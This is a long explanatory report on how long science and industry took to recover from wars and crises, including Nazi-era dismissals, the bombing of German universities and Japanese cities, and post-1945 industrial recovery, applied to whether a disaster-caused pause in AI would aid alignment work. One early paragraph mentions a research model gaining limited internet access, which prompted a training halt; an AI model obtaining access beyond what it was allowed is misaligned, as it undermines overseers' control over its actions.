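# How Long Science and Technology Take to Recover from Wars and Pandemics, and What This Implies for an Involuntary Pause in AI

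## What counts as recovery, and why does it matter for AI?

Wars, epidemics and the collapse of states have often interrupted scientific research and industry. Some of these interruptions ended within months, while others had effects that were still measurable decades later. Economists and historians have measured many of them, mostly to learn how countries rebuild. Their measurements are also relevant to whether a war or pandemic that stopped the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would stop it for long enough for AI safety research to benefit.

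Safety research here means alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. The worry is that capabilities research is advancing faster than alignment research. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

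If alignment is behind, anything that holds capabilities back while alignment work continues should help. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a rough calculation of this benefit. The danger from a superintelligent AI, one far smarter than the best humans in practically every field, comes mostly when someone first builds it, and alignment work done beforehand lowers it. Other dangers, such as asteroids or nuclear war, accumulate each year. So a year's delay is worthwhile as long as the alignment work done in that year removes more risk than the wait adds. By the paper's guess, a year of alignment work removes about one percentage point of risk (which amounts to assuming that the problem takes about fifty years to solve), while a year of exposure to natural disasters adds about 0.0001 of a point. Its strongest argument against delay is that other new technologies, such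 as synthetic biology, may also threaten humanity, and an aligned superintelligence could help people get through them.

That calculation assumes that alignment researchers keep working during the delay, which they may be unable to do in a disaster. An involuntary pause is a halt or sharp slowdown in AI development that is caused by a disaster, not chosen by a developer or government. OpenAI, by contrast, chose to stop training its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access in September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its defences and resumed training on 1 October. A war or pandemic may kill or scatter alignment researchers and cut the power to the computers they need. The effect of an involuntary pause therefore depends on both how long it lasts and how much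 alignment research survives it.

### Level, trend and delay

"Recovered" has two common meanings, and confusing them can throw an estimate off by decades. Output reaches level recovery when it returns to what it was before the disaster, and trend recovery when it returns to where its earlier growth would have taken it. Delay instead measures how many years later a given result arrives than it would have without the disaster.

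Suppose that a country's output stands at 100 and grows 5% a year, and that a disaster cuts it to 50 overnight. If output then grows 10% a year, it regains its old level after about 7 years, but it takes about 15 years to catch up with the old trend, which has kept rising in the meantime. If growth only returns to 5%, output regains its old level after about 14 years but never catches up with the old trend, and every later result arrives about 14 years late.

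If output grows at a rate *g* before a disaster, falls to a fraction *f* of its old size, and then grows at a rate *h*, level recovery takes ln(1/*f*) / ln(1+*h*) years. Trend recovery takes ln(1/*f*) / ln((1+*h*)/(1+*g*)) years and happens only if *h* is larger than *g*. The table adds a case in which growth is slower after the disaster than before it.

| Yearly growth after the fall | Old level regained after | Old trend regained after | Delay in reaching 100 | Delay in reaching 150 | Delay in reaching 200 |
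|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 15 years | 7 years | 3 years | under 1 year |
| 5% | 14 years | never | 14 years | 14 years | 14 years |
| 2.5% | 28 years | never | 28 years | 36 years | 42 years |

Output was at 100 when the disaster struck, so the delay in getting back to 100 always equals the time to level recovery. After that, the delay shrinks if output grows faster than it did before the disaster, stays the same if it grows at the old rate, and lengthens if it grows more slowly.

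Economists used to expect something like the first row after a recession, with a dip, a fast rebound, and a return to the old trend. The IMF's *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018) reports that the evidence fits the second row better. Growth returns to its long-run rate, but no rebound makes up the loss. Across 190 countries, banking crises permanently lowered output by about 10%. In an economy that grows 3% a year, a loss of that size sets output back by roughly three and a half years. Cerra, Fatas and Saxena note that output in many advanced economies was still clearly below its old trend a decade after the global financial crisis began.

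Financial crises don't destroy laboratories or kill engineers, though, so they are an unreliable guide to recovery from wars. After the Second World War, some countries seem to have followed the first row. The economic historian Tamás Vonyó interprets Hungary's long post-war boom as prolonged reconstruction, in which the economy returned to its long-run productive potential and then inevitably slowed.

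*Derek Price's Puzzles* (Griffith, 1988) examined how often scientific papers from 1961 cited work from each earlier year. Griffith was baffled to find that citations to work from the years after each world war returned to the line they would have followed if there had been no war. Science could instead have resumed its growth from the wartime low point, or after making up only part of the loss.

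Even after yearly output returns fully to trend, the running total still lacks the papers that nobody wrote during the war. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, the historian of science Derek Price (1951) tracked running totals, including one of papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of mathematics. The First World War left no visible mark on that total, but between 1940 and 1945 Price found a gap equivalent to about three years of normal work. That gap is a delay in the sense used here, and it is shorter than the war because some mathematicians kept publishing.

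### Why delay at the frontier is the measure that matters

The frontier is the most advanced science or technology in use anywhere in the world at a given time. Alignment researchers have until the first developer anywhere builds a dangerous system, so an involuntary pause gives them more time only to the extent that it delays the frontier. If a war wrecks one country's AI laboratories while another country's carry on, it may barely delay the frontier, even if the first country takes twenty years to recover.

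AI forecasters already use delay in this way. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how many years later AI milestones would arrive if growth slowed in compute, the computing power available to train and run AI systems. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks (in human working time) that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The forecast assumes that time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's. It uses a projection in which the growth of OpenAI's compute slows from about 2028. This is the third row of the table, with slower growth instead of a sudden fall. The delay is longer for more distant milestones, because more of the progress towards them happens during the slowdown. A given task length is therefore delayed more at 80% reliability than at 50%,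 which AI systems reach sooner.

Historical data rarely come in this form. Most of them measure level recovery in one country. *Réflexions sur des questions relatives à la reconstruction et à l'inflation* points out that writing on European reconstruction after 1945 conventionally measures recovery against the economic indices of the last pre-war year. That is a sensible way to judge whether people have as much coal and bread as they used to, but the figures need adjusting to estimate a delay at the frontier.

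One adjustment is to measure the delay from the start of a war rather than its end. Suppose a war begins in year 0 and ends in year 6, and output regains its pre-war level in year 11. A historian may well write that recovery took five years, but the next advance beyond the pre-war level comes eleven years late.

Another concerns catch-up growth, the fast growth of a country that is regaining or copying what is already known. A ruined country can buy foreign machines and read foreign journals, so it may grow much faster than it ever did before. A country at the frontier has nobody ahead to copy. After a worldwide disaster, AI developers would still have some of this advantage if papers, code and trained models survived, since repeating a known result is easier than finding it the first time. They would lose the advantage once they reached the point where they had stopped. In the arithmetic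 above, output would grow at 10% until it reached 100 and at 5% after that, which leaves every later result about 7 years late. The time to level recovery then equals the lasting delay, which is the best reason to take level recovery times seriously as evidence about AI. They can serve as a first estimate of delay, but only if the disaster hits everyone at the frontier.

### What researchers count

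The usual measure for science is the number of papers, because journals leave a record that can be counted long afterwards. Price, who was early to count papers this way, acknowledged that the boundaries of a field are hazy, that a trivial paper counts as much as an important one, and that the delay between doing research and publishing it is unknown and variable.

That last fault is worst just after a disaster. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) reports that the number of papers by Ukrainian scientists fell by about 10% between 2021 and 2022. Ganguli and Waldinger think this probably understates the harm, because papers appear long after the work is done and Russia did not invade until late February 2022. The drop may also be partly overstated, because the database they used was still adding papers from 2022 when they counted.

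The choice of time unit can hide a setback. Earlier studies of war and science often grouped data into blocks of 20 or 25 years. Simonton (1980), in *Techno-Scientific Activity and War*, points out that the dips of 1914–1919 and 1939–1945 are conspicuous in yearly figures but hard to see in blocks of that size. Studies that used such blocks may therefore have found that war did science no harm because they missed short declines.

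Citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, partly avoid the problem of trivial papers, since few scientists cite a paper they have no use for. But citation counts also depend on a paper's age. Griffith estimates that about half of all citations go to work from roughly the last five years, and that citations to older work drop by around 10% with each further year of age. A researcher who compares wartime papers with post-war papers has to allow for this to detect any damage from the war.

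Patents track invention more closely than papers do, but firms keep many inventions secret, and a country whose patent office has closed grants no patents. Industrial output is the least disputable of these measures, but also the furthest from the technological frontier. A factory that makes as many trucks as before the war may still be making the pre-war model. By this measure it has recovered, even though it lacks the better truck its engineers would have designed in the meantime.

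### People and equipment

How long a setback lasts depends a lot on what the disaster destroyed. Human capital is people and their skills and knowledge, here mainly scientists and engineers. Physical capital is buildings, laboratories, machines and equipment. Ganguli and Waldinger add the loss of contact with colleagues abroad as a third way war harms science.

Ukraine has suffered all of these. Of its top 100 universities, 22 had sustained physical destruction by the time of the study, and joint work with Russian scientists had fallen by more than 40%. The loss of people is harder to measure. Among 535 leading scientists, 5.4% had published from a foreign institution since the invasion. The Ukrainian government estimated that about 10% of all researchers had left, and one survey found 18.9%. Ganguli and Waldinger still conclude that the loss of people and the decline in foreign cooperation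 explain most of the fall in papers, and that physical damage had so far played only a minor part.

They also read the research on earlier wars and crises as showing that countries repair physical losses more easily than human ones. A government with money can build a new laboratory in a few years. Replacing an experienced scientist takes far longer, and because experienced scientists train the next generation, their absence harms the careers of students who never left. The first scientists to settle abroad also draw their colleagues after them.

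However, scientists who lost specialised equipment in explosions, fires and floods at research institutions suffered a substantial and persistent drop in research output, according to a study summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021). An instrument built for one line of research may be harder to replace than a lecture hall.

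AI depends heavily on equipment of the second kind. Training a frontier model takes data centres full of advanced chips, which only a few fabs (chip factories) can make. The lesson that people matter more than buildings, drawn from mathematicians with blackboards, may not apply to AI. A chip shortage would hold back alignment research as well as capabilities research because, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* observes, many alignment experiments have to be run on AI models. A disaster that destroyed enough compute to stop capabilities research could therefore stop much alignment research too.

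## How long did German science take to recover from dismissals and bombing?

German universities lost both scientists and buildings within about ten years, which makes it possible to compare the two losses. The Nazi government drove out many of the country's leading scientists in the 1930s, and Allied bombers then wrecked many of the laboratories. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger (2016) measured how each loss affected the same set of university departments. Departments that lost scientists were still publishing less when his data ended, while those that lost buildings suffered a smaller setback and recovered.

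### Dismissals and bombs

On 7 April 1933, about two months after coming to power, the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university scientists. It extended the law to Austria after annexing the country in 1938. By 1940 the universities had dismissed 15.0% of their physicists, 14.1% of chemists and 18.7% of mathematicians, according to *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012), a draft of the later article.

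On average, the dismissed scientists were better than those who stayed. The physicists among them had written 23.8% of their field's papers in leading journals before 1933, and those papers had received 64% of the citations. Eleven of the dismissed scientists, including Albert Einstein and Max Born, had won or would later win a Nobel Prize. Losses varied widely between departments. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians and almost 10% of its chemists, but no physicists.

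The bombing was also uneven, but this was because the bombers could not aim accurately. No Allied directive listed universities as targets. In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination, and one raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart also hit 25 other cities. Most of the damage to science departments came in 1944 and 1945. Incendiary bombs burned buildings, equipment, manuscripts and professors' private libraries.

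It is normally hard to tell whether good laboratories make a department productive or whether productive departments win the money for good laboratories. Inaccurate bombing helps economists separate the two, because bombs that fell more or less at random within a city were no more likely to hit the weaker departments.

### How the comparison works

Waldinger took the names of scientists from a directory of German-speaking scholars that appeared every five to ten years. The resulting data cover 105 physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at 35 German and Austrian universities at seven dates: 1926, 1931, 1940, 1950, 1961, 1970 and 1980. A department's output at each date is the number of papers its members published in leading journals over about five years, so the 1950 figure covers roughly 1947 to 1951. A second measure weights each paper by its citations.

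Chemists and mathematicians publish at very different rates, so Waldinger expressed output in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely departments in the same subject differ from their average. If output followed a bell curve, a department exactly in the middle that lost 0.2 standard deviations would drop from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. One that lost 0.05 would drop to about the 48th. (Real publication counts are more lopsided than a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide.)

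The regression is a statistical method that separates three influences on a department's output: its usual level, the general level across all departments at that date, and the size of its losses. It estimates the effect of the losses separately for each date. A department that lost scientists therefore counts as damaged in 1970 only if its output grew less between 1931 and 1970 than the output of departments that lost none.

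By this method, losing 10% of its scientists, or about one person in the average department of 1931, cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, but only temporarily. These figures are from the published article. The 2012 draft gives 0.21 for scientists and the same figure for buildings.

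Departments with dismissals were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years after most of the dismissals. The data end that year, so the gap may have faded soon afterwards or lasted much longer.

By the draft's estimate, the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output in leading journals by 9,576 papers between 1933 and 1980, or 33.5%. Bombing reduced the output of the departments it hit by 1,028 papers between 1944 and 1980, or 5.7%. The dismissed scientists themselves wrote only 1,181 such papers, so other people in their departments would have written most of the papers lost to the dismissals.

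### Why the loss of people lasted

Departments that lost scientists in 1933 were still producing less in 1980, partly because some had stayed smaller. Waldinger found that their smaller size explains only some of the lost output. A more important reason was that departments hired less able scientists afterwards, especially if they had lost very good ones. Good scientists attract other good scientists, so the weaker appointees attracted fewer of them in the next generation.

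The figures for star scientists fit this account. Losing a scientist who ranked in the top 5% by citations before the dismissals lowered a department's long-run output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for losing any scientist. Waldinger's earlier research found little sign that the scientists who stayed became less productive, so the fall in output is unlikely to have come from their doing much worse work without brilliant colleagues nearby.

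More recent evidence gives colleagues a bigger role. *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery* attributes 50 to 60% of the variation in scientists' output to the institutions where they work, and around two-thirds of that to the presence of star researchers. It also finds that a scientist's output responds to the institution's total output. These findings are hard to reconcile with the German scientists who kept producing as before, although science has become more collaborative since the 1930s. Whether or not colleagues matter this much, a department that loses its best people takes a long time to recover.

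The estimate for lost scientists probably overstates the effect of a war or pandemic, because the scientists the Nazi government dismissed were unusually talented. A disease or bombing campaign would kill scientists more or less regardless of ability, and a random 10% would include fewer exceptional ones. But a disaster that struck the few places where leading AI researchers work could closely resemble the dismissals.

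### When did the bombed departments recover?

Bombed departments were behind in 1950 and had caught up by 1961. There are no observations in between, so they could have recovered at any point from about five to sixteen years after the war. The history of the rebuilding suggests the later part of that range. Universities at first lacked money, building supplies and skilled craftsmen, and some required students to do up to 1,000 hours of reconstruction work. Most finished rebuilding by the end of the 1950s, though some work continued into the 1960s.

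Even 1961 is less secure than it looks. It depends on how one measures the destruction, and the draft tries several ways.

| Measure of destruction | Effect of 10% destruction in 1950 | Effect in 1961 | Effect in 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department's own buildings | −0.05 | none detectable | none, or slightly positive |
| All science buildings at the university | −0.11 | still negative, on weaker evidence | none |
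| The department's own buildings, corrected for errors in the records | −0.13 | −0.11 | none |

The second measure accounts for universities sharing out their surviving space. A bombed chemistry department could move in with the physicists, which spread the effects of the damage across departments and made them harder to detect in any one. Universities could not replace lost chemists with physicists in the same way. The third measure corrects for errors in the archival data. Some universities described the damage only in words, which Waldinger had to convert into percentages, and random errors of this kind make an effect look smaller than it is. With the correction, the estimated setback from bombing was more than twice as large and lasted beyond 1961. By 1970 it had disappeared on every measure. A cautious reading is that bombed departments took between 5 and 25 years to catch up.

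By 1970 the bombed departments may have been slightly ahead of those that had not been bombed, perhaps because new laboratories were better than old ones. The evidence for this is weak.

Bombing had about the same effect in all three subjects, even though chemists depend more on laboratories than mathematicians do. The samples for each subject are small, so the study could have missed a real difference. Laboratories were also cheap. A Progress Forum post about the study, also titled *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, reproduces the damage claims from two institutes at the University of Cologne after a severe air raid. The Chemical Institute claimed about $300,000 in 2011 dollars and the Institute of Applied Physics just over $800,000, less than a single modern instrument can cost.

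Waldinger makes the same reservation in a summary for the London School of Economics, writing that it is unclear how far the historical result applies today because research now relies much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, the study of laboratory accidents mentioned earlier, also found that scientists recovered quickly if the equipment they lost was generic rather than specialised.

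AI is hard to classify under this distinction. Advanced chips are generic in the sense that one data centre can do another's work, so a laboratory that lost its data centre could rent someone else's, much as the German chemists moved in with the physicists. But this works only while there is spare capacity. If a disaster destroyed most of the world's advanced chips and the fabs that make them, there would be none to rent, and replacing them would cost far more than replacing the contents of a chemistry building in Cologne.

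A disaster could cause the loss of both people and equipment. Waldinger found that each loss made the other slightly worse. In 1950, a department that had lost one scientist and then 10% of its buildings published 0.03 standard deviations less than the two separate effects would predict. This extra loss had disappeared by 1961.

### What a comparison between departments cannot show

Waldinger's regression controls for the general level of output at each date, so it leaves out any harm that affected all departments equally. That harm was large after 1945, because every department in Germany faced a ruined economy and even undamaged ones had lost years of normal work and contact with colleagues abroad. The bombed departments recovered only in the sense that they caught up with other German and Austrian departments, which may themselves have been producing far less than they would have without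 the war.

The comparison can also overstate Germany's loss, so the estimate of 9,576 missing papers may be too high. A gifted young mathematician who would once have gone to Göttingen, the centre of world mathematics before 1933, may have taken a post at an undamaged German university instead. That would widen the gap between the two departments without any loss to Germany as a whole.

National figures, which include the shared losses, look much worse. *University vs. Research Institute?* (Dusdal, Powell and colleagues, 2020) estimates that scientists based in Germany contributed to 70% of the scientific papers published in Europe in 1900. That share began to fall steeply around 1940 and was below 10% by 1970. By the 1980s it had rebounded to just under 20%, where it stayed. Germany also lost its lead in Nobel Prizes after the war, and the United States became dominant. Some of the dismissed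 scientists helped build up research in the countries that took them in, including the United States.

Germany's share of Europe's papers fell even though its output grew. It published about 4,400 papers in 1900, 70 per cent of Europe's total, and more than 74,000 in 2010. Its share fell partly because scientists in many other countries began to publish far more, which they might well have done without the war and the dismissals. The share was also still low in 1970, when Waldinger could no longer find any effect of the bombing. By this measure Germany did not regain its old dominance of European science, although by 2010 only the United States and China published more papers. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the decline was due to the war and the dismissals.

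Scholars also disagree on how many scientists Germany expelled. Dusdal and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 3,000 between 1931 and 1939, about 40% of all scientists at German universities. Waldinger's figures of 14 to 19% cover only scientists in three subjects who had the right to give lectures, from junior faculty to full professors. A count that includes other staff and fields could be higher. If the larger estimate is right, the shared loss was also larger.

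The newest and most optimistic account is *A natural experiment reveals the impact of geopolitical shocks* (Zhou, Akbaritabar and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research. The researchers used journal publications and regional economic data to follow research in East and West Germany over the past 60 years and compare both with Austria and Switzerland. They found that East and West German research organisations recovered from the war in a similar manner, even though the East had a communist government and the West a market economy. They take this as a sign that strong research systems are resilient.

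That finding and a loss that lasted until at least 1980 can both be true, because the two studies made different comparisons. Waldinger compared damaged departments with undamaged ones, while Zhou and colleagues compared East and West Germany, each of which contained both kinds. If the dismissals had held back a fifth of the departments in each half, Waldinger's method would detect the harm, but the two halves would still recover at the same pace. Waldinger found that leaving out the East German departments barely changed the results, which fits this explanation.

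A country can also recover by adding new departments, even if its damaged ones do not recover. The number of scientists in Waldinger's three subjects rose steeply after 1926, apart from a dip around 1941 that lasted until 1950 in chemistry. West Germany then rapidly founded universities and colleges, including 34 in 1971 alone, according to Dusdal and colleagues. Germany's share of European papers rebounded after this expansion. Much of the growth probably came from new institutions rather than from Göttingen regaining its old position.

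The optimistic account calls for caution. The two halves of Germany could have recovered "in a similar manner" while both fell short of their old trend by the same amount. The controls are also imperfect. Austria had suffered dismissals and bombing too, so comparing Germany with it would hide some of the damage. A comparison with Switzerland would exaggerate the damage, because Switzerland took in some of the dismissed scientists. Dusdal and colleagues also report that East Germany published little in Western journals and that West German organisations produced most of the growth in papers between 1950 and 1990. The two regions could still have recovered at a similar pace from very different levels, but East Germany's recovery is hard to measure if much of its work appeared in journals that the databases leave out.

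The length of an involuntary pause would depend more on the whole research system than on any one department. If war destroyed a leading AI laboratory, its rivals and successors could carry the work forward even if the laboratory never regained its position. Waldinger's figure of fifty years is therefore a poor estimate of how long a pause would last. It is better evidence about a small field that depends on a few exceptional people in a few places, as alignment research arguably does.

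### East German science after 1990

East Germany went through another upheaval in 1990, when it joined West Germany. The new authorities replaced the East's university system with the West German model and set out to remove politics from its research and teaching. Boelmann, Janys and Santiago Wolf (2026) report in *A Missed Opportunity?* that universities replaced nearly all professors of social science but left the science and engineering faculty largely unchanged. They also note that professors in the East had previously had less money for research than their Western colleagues.

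Zhou and colleagues find that reunification and West German control changed what East German institutions worked on, and conclude that a country can remodel its research system within about a decade. Departments that lost scientists to the dismissals of the 1930s took much longer to recover, but East Germany's circumstances were far easier. Most of its scientists kept their posts, and universities that needed new professors could recruit them from West Germany, a rich neighbour with the same language and plenty of trained academics. After a worldwide disaster, no country would have such a neighbour.

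Even then, East and West German science merged more in some fields than in others. Jun, Pinheiro and colleagues (2017), in *Meet me in the middle*, traced who wrote papers with whom in Germany between 1974 and 2014. Among the 20 largest academic fields, those in which East and West had published similar amounts before 1990 became more integrated than those that one side had dominated. Where one side dominated, the other may have had too few scientists to work with, or its scientists may have had little to offer as partners.

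## How fast did German, Japanese and Soviet industry recover after 1945?

German industry recovered from the war sooner than German science did. West German factories regained their pre-war output in 1950, about five years after the surrender, and Japanese factories took about six years. Soviet industry took roughly three years, if the official figures are right. West Germany and Japan needed much longer to return to their pre-war trend.

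| Country | Low point of industrial output | Old level regained | Old trend regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | about 20% of the pre-war level, start of 1946 (all Germany) | 1950 | between about 1954 and 1960 |
| Japan | about 30% of the 1934–36 level, 1946 | about 1951 | between about 1960 and 1968 |
| Soviet Union | 77% of the 1940 level, 1946 (official figure) | 1948 | no reliable estimate |

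The German low point comes from *The Audit of Defeat*, an account of the German economy at the end of the war, and the later figures come from the official *Index der industriellen Produktion 1948—1952*, which sets output in 1936 at 100. West German output averaged 63.0 in 1948 and 89.8 in 1949, then passed 100 in 1950. The recovery took five years from the end of the war, but it only returned West German industry to roughly its output of fourteen years earlier.

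The trend dates are rough, because they depend on how fast industry would have grown without the war. If West German industry had grown 3% a year from 1936, its output in 1949 would have been about 47% above its 1936 level. Output grew about 10% a year in the 1950s, which would have closed the gap around 1956 or 1957. Assuming a 2% trend moves the date to 1954, and assuming 4% moves it to 1960. The Japanese dates assume growth of 14% a year after 1951 and a pre-war trend of 5% or 7%, since Japanese industry had been growing faster before the war.

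The Soviet figures are the least reliable. With 1940 at 100, the official index stood at 92 in 1945, 77 in 1946 and 118 in 1948. Soviet statisticians valued goods at 1926–27 prices and often entered new products at high initial prices, which exaggerated growth. Weapons were also a large part of output in 1945, so some of the fall in 1946 came from factories switching to civilian goods. Western economists who recalculated the figures found much slower growth, but they too generally put the return to pre-war output in the late 1940s, so that date is more trustworthy than the growth rates. Estimating when output returned to its pre-war trend would require a believable growth rate for the 1930s, when the government was forcing through industrialisation and the statistics were already inflated.

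### Why output came back so quickly

Most industrial machinery in what became West Germany survived the war. Bombing and ground fighting destroyed only 17.4% of the region's industrial fixed assets and significantly damaged only 6.5% of its machinery and equipment. Firms had also invested heavily during the war, and Vonyó says in an article from Bocconi University that West Germany's manufacturing capacity had grown.

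Japan lost more of its industry. The economists Davis and Weinstein report that Allied bombing destroyed about two-thirds of productive capacity in the 66 Japanese cities it targeted. Yet Japanese industry took only about a year longer than West German industry to regain its old level, so surviving machinery can't fully explain the recovery.

Skilled workers also survived in large numbers. Almost 6 million Germans died in the war, but between 11 and 14 million refugees, mostly ethnic Germans expelled from territories further east, arrived in what remained of Germany. According to Vonyó, West Germany ended up with more workers and more industrial equipment than ever before. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people and had no comparable influx to replace them. Its quick return to pre-war output shows that a planned economy could rebuild heavy industry despite such losses, though this kept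 its people very poor.

West Germany had the workers and machines, but output stayed low for a long time, at first because of bottlenecks in transport and coal. Broken bridges, canals and railway yards kept coal from leaving the Ruhr, the main mining region, and without coal there was little steel or electricity to repair the railways. Japan had a similar problem, and from 1947 its government gave coal mines and steelworks priority access to each other's products. By 1948 West German energy production was 12% above its 1936 level. Mining had reached 81% of its 1936 level, and production of investment goods, such as machinery, was still at 51%.

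The housing shortage held industry back for longer, which shows how a disaster can slow an industry by destroying something outside it. Bombers had burned down the homes of city workers, many of whom moved to the countryside, where there were few factories. *The bombing of Germany* (Vonyó 2012) compares regions of West Germany between 1939 and 1950 and finds that the economy remained severely disrupted for as long as the cities lacked housing. Urban factories stood partly idle because they could not get enough workers, while rural areas with plenty of workers grew.

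West Germany replaced its currency in June 1948. The old money bought little at official prices, so firms had been hoarding goods and raw materials instead of selling them. Once they could sell for money that would buy things, goods appeared in the shops and reported output jumped. Part of that jump was output that firms had previously been hiding. In June 1948, energy production was twice as high as reported industrial output, with both measured relative to 1936. Energy production then rose only 17% by September, far too little to explain the jump in reported output. German economists at the time therefore assumed that true output before the reform had been 15 to 25% higher than reported. If they were right, the recovery started earlier and was less sudden than the official index suggests.

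Later growth relied more on foreign technology. Firms in Germany and Japan could buy American machines, license American patents and send engineers to see how American factories worked. In the early 1950s, for example, the small Tokyo company that later became Sony licensed the transistor from the American manufacturer Western Electric, in far less time than it would have needed to invent one. Some industries, such as aircraft, had to wait because the occupying powers had banned them.

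### Jánossy's trend line

The simplest theory explains catch-up growth by a shortage of capital. If a war destroys half of a country's machines but kills few of its workers, each new machine is unusually valuable because there are workers waiting to use it. Returns on investment are high, and the economy grows fast. As machines become plentiful again, each new one adds less, and growth slows to its normal rate. In this theory, the destruction has no permanent effect unless the war also changed the country's technology or institutions.

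The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued that every country's output has a long-run trend line. After a war pushes output below the line, growth is faster than usual until output returns to it, and then growth falls, often abruptly. Jánossy thought that the line depended mainly on the skills of the workforce, which keep developing even when there is too little equipment to use them fully. His theory can be tested, because it implies that the countries furthest below their lines in 1945 should have grown fastest afterwards and slowed down as they reached them.

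*Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* tested Jánossy's theory on the long boom of the 1950s and 1960s. It found that reconstruction explained most of the speed of growth in the core industrial countries of the West, and most of the differences in growth between them. Growth in the labour force also contributed substantially. The boom ended when reconstruction did. On this reading, some countries did not fully return to trend until around 1970, well after the dates in the table.

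Rival explanations include convergence, in which poorer countries grow faster than richer ones whether or not they have had a war, and structural modernisation, mainly the movement of workers from farms into more productive factory jobs. *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) found that the post-war shock and its consequences explained West Germany's rapid growth in that decade better than either. The question is not settled. *The Statistical Underestimation of Structural Modernisation in Europe's Postwar Golden Age* (Kelly, 2025), a master's dissertation, argues that convergence and standard growth models do not explain the record well enough.

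The dispute matters here because only growth from reconstruction counts as recovery from the war. If West Germany grew fast because farm workers were moving into factories, some of that growth would have happened without a war, and its growth rate in the 1950s would be a poor guide to how fast an economy can recover.

Efficiency recovered more slowly than output. *The Wartime Origins of the Wirtschaftswunder* (Vonyó, 2014) attributes all the growth of West German industry between 1938 and 1955 to additional labour and capital, and none to higher productivity. Productivity had fallen after the war and took a decade to recover, so West German industry used its workers and machines about as efficiently in 1955 as in 1938. Vonyó blames the slow recovery on the housing shortage and on the division of Germany, which cut factories off from their suppliers and customers.

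Productivity is probably the most relevant German measure for AI, because it is closer than output to what we mean by a technological frontier. Output recovered in 1950, but by productivity Germany lost about seventeen years. One advantage of this backlog was that German industry could keep growing unusually fast through the 1960s, because it still had so much productivity growth to catch up on.

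### How much did the Marshall Plan contribute?

The conventional account credits Germany's recovery to the currency reform of 1948 and the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe that began the same year. World Finance's *The German economic miracle, then and now* notes that the first shipments reached Germany in early July, only weeks after the reform, so the effects of the two are hard to separate by timing alone.

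In a 2018 book, Vonyó traces the growth to the enlarged industrial base and workforce that the war had left behind, rather than to either of these causes. He also points out that West Germany was hardly a free market, since the government controlled many prices and intervened widely.

The evidence favours sceptics of the Marshall Plan's role in the recovery. West Germany received about $1.4 billion of the roughly $13 billion that the United States gave under the plan. West German industry had reached almost 90% of its 1936 output by 1949, before many factories built with Marshall money could have been running. The Soviet Union took no Marshall aid and regained its pre-war output at about the same time, although it seized a great deal of equipment from Germany.

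The best argument that the Marshall Plan mattered is that it relieved bottlenecks. West Germany had few dollars with which to buy food, cotton and fuel abroad, so a mill with good machines could stand idle for lack of cotton. In that situation, a fairly small amount of aid can raise output a lot. The plan probably brought the recovery forward somewhat, but it can hardly explain fast growth that lasted until around 1970.

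### Bombed cities in Japan and Germany

National figures combine the effect of bombing with everything else that happened after 1945. To isolate its effect, several groups of economists have compared heavily bombed places with lightly bombed ones in the same country, much as Waldinger did with university departments.

The best-known study, by Davis and Weinstein (2002), follows the populations of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. Wartime bombing destroyed 2.2 million buildings in the 66 targeted cities, almost half of the total, and killed 300,000 people. About 80% of the cities in the sample were almost undamaged, including Kyoto, which American planners spared because they thought destroying such a historic city might strengthen Japan's will to resist.

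Davis and Weinstein tested whether cities that lost population relative to other cities between 1940 and 1947 grew faster afterwards. They used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the part of the loss caused by the bombing. They estimated a single coefficient, for which 0 would mean that the loss was permanent and −1 would mean that later growth had reversed all of it.

By 1960 the coefficient was −1.05, so the typical bombed city had completely regained its share of the population within fifteen years. This could be misleading if American bombers had hit the cities that were growing fastest anyway. After allowing for growth between 1925 and 1940, Davis and Weinstein found that bombed cities had made up about 76% of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Government reconstruction money made little difference, accounting for less than one percentage point of the 55–96%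 growth in the four worst-hit cities.

The return of people who had fled probably doesn't fully explain why bombed cities regained their populations. In most of these cities, only about 1% of residents died, and the rest of the lost population had fled because their houses were gone. But the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, and both cities still returned to their old growth paths, although Hiroshima seems to have taken a little longer than other cities.

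Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that the pattern of where people lived and worked in Hiroshima had recovered within five years. They attribute this to people and businesses wanting to be near one another. Their model also allows for an outcome in which the old centre does not recover.

Industry also returned to the same places. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein followed eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities. A typical city regained its pre-war share of national manufacturing and even the industries it had specialised in. This suggests that a destroyed cluster of specialised firms might re-form, though wartime Japan had nothing as specialised as a modern chip factory.

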